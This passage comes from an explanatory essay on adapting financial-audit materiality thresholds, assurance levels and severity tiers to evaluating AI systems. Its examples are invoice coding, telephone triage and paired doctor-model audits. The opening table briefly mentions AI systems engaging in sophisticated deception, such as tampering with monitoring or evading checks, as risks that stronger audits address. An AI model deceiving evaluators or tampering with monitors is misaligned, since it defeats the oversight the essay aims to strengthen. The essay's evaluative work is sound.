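| 3: high | Several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all these companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January, they wrote that levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

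An audit conclusion needs both an assurance level, which describes how confident the auditor is, and a materiality threshold, which describes how bad an error has to be before it counts. In one of the paper's examples of a level 1 conclusion, the auditor has spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that it can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Readers can tell that the test was short, but not what "reliably" means. If the system succeeded once in 50 attempts, one auditor might call that unreliable and another might call it alarming.

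AI audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, for instance because the company has given the system a new tool or relaxed a filter. They want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect audits of a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and audits of a company's governance to last longest.

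### A clinical audit with a limit set in advance

An AI system can catch doctors' mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Hospitals often assume that a system will catch some, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital test this assumption on its own cases before using one. A doctor records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, the model gets the same information, and evaluators compare both with a reference answer.

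Their worked example has 1,000 invented cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| **Doctor wrong** | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. They are actually both wrong in 1.5%, about 2.1 times as many.

In the example, the hospital sets its limit before the audit. It rejects the model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent, which here means more than about 0.86% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for the shared error rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Its lower end is just above the limit, so the model fails. If the interval had included the limit, the hospital would have had to review more cases or restrict how doctors used the model. Amoei and colleagues also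 want a tighter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm.

Such an audit is hard to pass. Even if the errors are independent, a model with these error rates would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. A small hospital could therefore spend a lot of time on an audit that models almost never pass.

A limit on the ratio is also a poor guide to how many patients are at risk. Suppose a doctor and a model are each wrong in 20% of cases, independently. Both are wrong in 4% of cases, as expected, so they pass. Another pair are each wrong in 2% of cases and both wrong in 0.1%. That is 2.5 times the expected 0.04%, so they fail, although their shared errors are 40 times rarer. Amoei and colleagues also require the model to be accurate enough, which would probably rule out the first pair. But a limit on the number of patients both would get wrong is closer to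 what a hospital cares about.

The proposal is still untested. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, no one has published this four-way comparison for a hospital's own cases.

### An illustrative procedure

The following steps combine these ideas with the auditors' rules. They are an illustration, not an official standard.

1. **Name the user and the decision.** "An accountant preparing the annual accounts" is specific enough to work with, but "business users" isn't.
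2. **Choose a base amount.** This should be a figure that matters to the user, such as pre-tax income. If there isn't one, use severity tiers.
3. **Set the thresholds before testing.** Record the reasons, so that nobody can choose a more convenient threshold after seeing the errors.
4. **List the overrides.** These are errors that count at any size, such as breaking the law or inventing evidence.
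5. **Sample by stakes.** Test the cases that could do the most damage more heavily than the rest.
6. **Record the errors.** Leave out clearly trivial ones, but first add up any that share a cause.
7. **Judge the errors singly and then together.** Look for errors that cancel out, and for errors that affect the same group of people.
8. **State a conclusion and how confident you are in it.** An evaluator could approve the system, approve it with an exception, reject it or decline to conclude, as auditors do with accounts. The conclusion should also say which version it covers and when it lapses.

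### Two systems that code invoices

Suppose the invented company with $4 million in pre-tax income wants an AI system to code its purchase invoices, which means deciding which account each cost belongs in. It tries two systems on the same 10,000 invoices, a full year's purchases totaling $50 million. The user is the accountant who prepares the annual accounts. As before, overall materiality is $200,000, or 5% of pre-tax income, the tolerable misstatement is $150,000, and the clearly trivial amount is $10,000.

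Each system gets 200 invoices wrong by treating an expense as equipment that the company will keep for years. Each error therefore makes this year's income look too high.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Small errors | 200 of $100 | 195 of $100 |
| Large errors | None | 5 of $60,000 |
| Total error | $20,000 | $319,500 |
| Share of pre-tax income | 0.5% | 8.0% |

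The systems have the same accuracy, but System B's total error is about 16 times as large and well above overall materiality. Its errors are material only in combination, since even a $60,000 error is less than a third of the $200,000 threshold. The $100 errors go on the list for both systems because they share a cause and add up to more than $10,000, but their total is too small to affect the result.

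In practice, the company would probably check only a sample. If it chose 1,250 of the 10,000 invoices at random, it would have about a 51% chance of missing all five large errors. If it instead selected 1,250 dollars by monetary-unit sampling, it would check every invoice of $40,000 or more and be certain to find all five errors.

The same sampling method would typically give System A an upper limit of about $146,000, if the wrong invoices are for about $5,000 each. The evaluator could then report 95% confidence that the system's total error on these invoices is below the tolerable misstatement of $150,000. This conclusion would no longer apply if the developer changed the model or the company started buying very different things.

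Instead of rejecting System B, the evaluator might approve it for invoices under $40,000 and have a person check the rest. A total of $50 million can include at most 1,250 invoices of $40,000 or more, and probably includes far fewer. If the person catches all five large errors, the remaining errors total $19,500. The company could add a few deliberate errors to the large invoices to test whether the person catches them.

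Now suppose System B's large errors go in both directions. It treats three repair bills as equipment, which overstates income by $180,000, and two machines as repairs, which understates it by $120,000. Including the small errors, the net effect on income is $79,500, far below overall materiality.

An auditor judging total income for that year can use the net figure. An evaluator deciding whether to trust System B next year shouldn't rely on it, because the errors may not cancel out again. If the system makes five errors of the same size, each equally likely to overstate or understate income, there is a 1 in 16 chance that they all go the same way and income is wrong by about $300,000. If the errors have a common cause, such as a tendency to mistake large repairs for equipment, they could all go the same way every year, so it makes sense to report both figures.

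Suppose System A also approves a $3,000 invoice from a firm under government sanctions, which the company cannot legally pay. The invoice is less than a third of the clearly trivial amount, and approving it lowers the system's accuracy only from 98% to 97.99%. But paying a sanctioned firm is on the list of overrides, so the error is material whatever the amount.

This rule is stricter than the SEC staff's list of qualitative factors, under which concealing an unlawful transaction may make a small misstatement material. The stricter rule is reasonable because the company is deciding whether to let a system approve payments, and one illegal payment shows that the system doesn't reliably block them. A simple fix could be to have ordinary software compare each supplier's name with the official sanctions list before the company pays.

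### A medical advice tool

Medical errors have no equivalent of pre-tax income, so a hospital would need severity tiers and absolute limits. Suppose nurses on a hospital's telephone line want an AI tool to help them decide which callers need emergency care. They get 100,000 calls a year, of which 5,000 are emergencies. The hospital considers how grave each kind of error is, how many people it could affect and how hard it is to put right, and then sets these limits:

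| Tier | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Tells someone having a stroke to rest at home | 1 in 1,000 emergency calls |
| Moderate | Sends someone with a cold to the emergency department | 1 in 10 other calls |
| Trivial | Gives an old name for a clinic | None, unless it causes something worse |

To pass, a tool has to meet each limit with 95% confidence. The hospital also lists errors that override these limits, such as inventing a test result or revealing another patient's records.

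A random sample of 4,000 calls would include only about 200 emergencies. Even if the tool handled them all correctly, it could still miss up to 1.5% of emergencies, or 75 a year. The hospital therefore tests it on 3,000 emergencies and 1,000 other calls. The emergencies must be different cases, because 3,000 versions of the same few strokes would give much less evidence.

Two tools get these results:

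| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies in 3,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Upper limit on missed emergencies | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Unnecessary emergency visits in 1,000 other calls | 60 | 10 |
| Accuracy on the normal mix of calls | 94.3% | 99.0% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Tool Y is much more accurate because it handles non-emergency calls better, and most calls aren't emergencies. It would also score better if errors were weighted by severity, using NOHARM's ratio of 24 to 1 between severe and mild errors. In a normal year, Tool X would cause about 5,700 unnecessary visits. Tool Y would cause about 950 and miss about five emergencies, for a weighted total of 950 + 5 × 24 = 1,070, compared with 5,700 for Tool X. But Tool Y exceeds the hospital's limit for critical errors, which can't be offset by avoiding unnecessary visits.

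The hospital also has to look at who the missed callers were. If all three of Tool Y's missed emergencies were among the 150 callers who spoke little English, its rate for that group would be 2%, or 20 times the limit. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate of 0.1% might think that Tool Y needed a slight improvement, when it was unsafe for that group.

Absolute limits are common in safety engineering. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Tests alone couldn't prove that an aircraft met this target, because they would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a catastrophe. An evaluator checking a limit this strict also needs evidence about how the system works and what would stop a failure from spreading.

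### General-purpose models serve no single decision

A chatbot may write poems, legal letters and diet plans, so its developer can't identify a single user and decision to test errors against. Bank regulators avoid this problem by looking at how each bank uses a model. The Federal Reserve points out that a similar model can present different risks at two banks. Likewise, the invented company can assess its system on invoices alone, whatever else the system can do. Company accounts also inform many different decisions, and courts assess materiality by considering a hypothetical reasonable investor.

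This answer works better for organizations that use a model than for its developer. A developer could test the most common high-stakes uses and set limits on outcomes that almost anyone would consider severe, such as a death or the loss of someone's savings, but it would still miss uses nobody had thought of. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company's main product can miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, such as an internal research model.

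People may also start using a model for something new, in which case the bank regulators advise extra analysis. MathWorks' *Under SR 26-2, Misclassification Is the New Model Risk* recommends a mandatory reassessment before a bank reuses any model. A bank could follow this advice, but someone who asks a homework chatbot about chest pain won't have it reassessed first. The developer of a popular chatbot should therefore probably assume that people will ask it medical questions, whatever its stated purpose.

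### Many tasks have no base amount

The telephone line shows that a materiality test can work without measuring errors in money, but it still needs a denominator. The denominator should include only the cases in which the error could have happened, as with the chatbot's dangerous doses. The hospital therefore divides missed emergencies by emergency calls, not by all calls.

Some tasks don't need a materiality test. A bank may do little more than monitor its immaterial models, and the developer of a poetry app could reasonably just ask people which poems they prefer.

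The objection is stronger when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Suppose an AI system slightly favours one political party when it summarizes the news. No single summary misleads anyone very much, so the evaluator might put each one in the lowest tier. But if 50 million people read the summaries every day, the total effect could change an election. The evaluator could add up errors that share a cause, as in the invoice example, but small changes in people's opinions have no obvious unit. A limit on the average slant might help, but the evaluator would have to choose it without knowing how much slant it takes to change a vote.

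### Developers can tune a system to the threshold

A developer that knows the threshold may try to get just below it. Sometimes the evaluator wants this. If the developer of System B fixes the system's large errors to pass, the company's accounts become more accurate.

Improving the system only on the test is a problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to run tests where the developer can't see them. The developer could then know the limit, 1 missed emergency in 1,000, but not which emergencies are in the test.

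A bad system can also pass through repeated attempts. Suppose a tool misses 1 in 1,000 emergencies. It has about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 test emergencies without a miss. If the developer submits ten equally bad versions, each tested on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The evaluator should limit the number of attempts, or at least publish the failures along with the pass.

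People can also game the standard by putting a system or an error in a lower tier than it deserves. MathWorks, which sells modelling software to banks, warns that staff could downgrade models to save themselves work. It recommends choosing the higher tier in borderline cases, because failing to check a model that turns out to be material has such serious consequences. But staff who treat everything as material have less time for the models most likely to do damage.

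The bank regulators suggest "effective challenge", in which independent experts question the bank's decisions about a model and have enough influence to change them. An AI developer could have independent experts challenge its severity tiers in the same way. But experts who depend on the developer for their next contract may not challenge it hard.

### Rights and lives resist trade-offs

Some people object to any standard that tolerates a few deaths or rights violations in exchange for convenience. Absolute limits partly answer this objection, because the hospital can't excuse a missed stroke by citing the unnecessary visits that Tool Y avoids.

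Choosing Tool X still involves a trade-off, because the hospital accepts about 4,750 extra visits a year to avoid about five missed emergencies, or 950 visits for each one. If the emergency department is already full, those visits could delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill. The hospital also chose a limit of 1 in 1,000, which required 3,000 tests. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would have required 30,000.

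A strict limit can lead to more deaths if the alternative is worse. Suppose Tool X doesn't exist, and nurses working alone miss 1 in 200 emergencies, or 25 a year. Tool Y would miss about five. If the hospital rejected it for failing the limit, nurses would tell about 20 more callers a year to stay at home when they needed emergency care. In NOHARM, too, doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than any model's advice. The hospital should compare a tool with what would happen without it. It could use Tool Y with extra protection for callers who speak little English, such as sending all their calls to an experienced nurse.

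Rights are harder to handle this way. If Tool Y deliberately gave worse advice to callers of one religion, most people would find that unacceptable even if every group did better than with nurses alone. An override is more suitable than a limit here. However, a test can't prove that a system never violates a right, so the hospital would also need a way for callers to complain and get a decision changed.

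Anyone who applies a materiality standard still has to make these trade-offs, but the standard can require the hospital to state them before it sees the results. Patients can then object to a limit of 1 in 1,000 in a way that they can't object to an accuracy of 99%.

### Users may or may not catch the errors

A wrong answer does no harm if a doctor notices it in time, which may be a reason not to fail a tool for it. But developers can easily overestimate how often doctors will notice. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which incorrect advice from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

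A sensible default is to assume that nobody will catch an error unless the hospital has evidence that someone will. The paired audit can provide some of that evidence. In the 1,000-case example, the model was wrong in 75 cases, and the doctors were also wrong in 15 of those, or 20%. They could therefore catch at most 80% of the model's errors. Someone who looked only at the doctors' overall error rate of 9.5% would have expected them to catch more than 90%.

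Even 80% is probably too high, because the doctors in the audit hadn't seen the model's answer. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with doctors who are using the model. They also want doctors to record their own judgement before they see its answer.

A doctor can also influence the model. In an analysis of 58 cases from another trial, the model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should not show the model what the doctor thinks.

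The hospital also has to repeat the audit after a major update, because a more accurate model can be a worse safety check. For example, a new version might be wrong in 5% of cases instead of 7.5%, while the share of cases in which both it and the doctor are wrong doubles from 1.5% to 3%.
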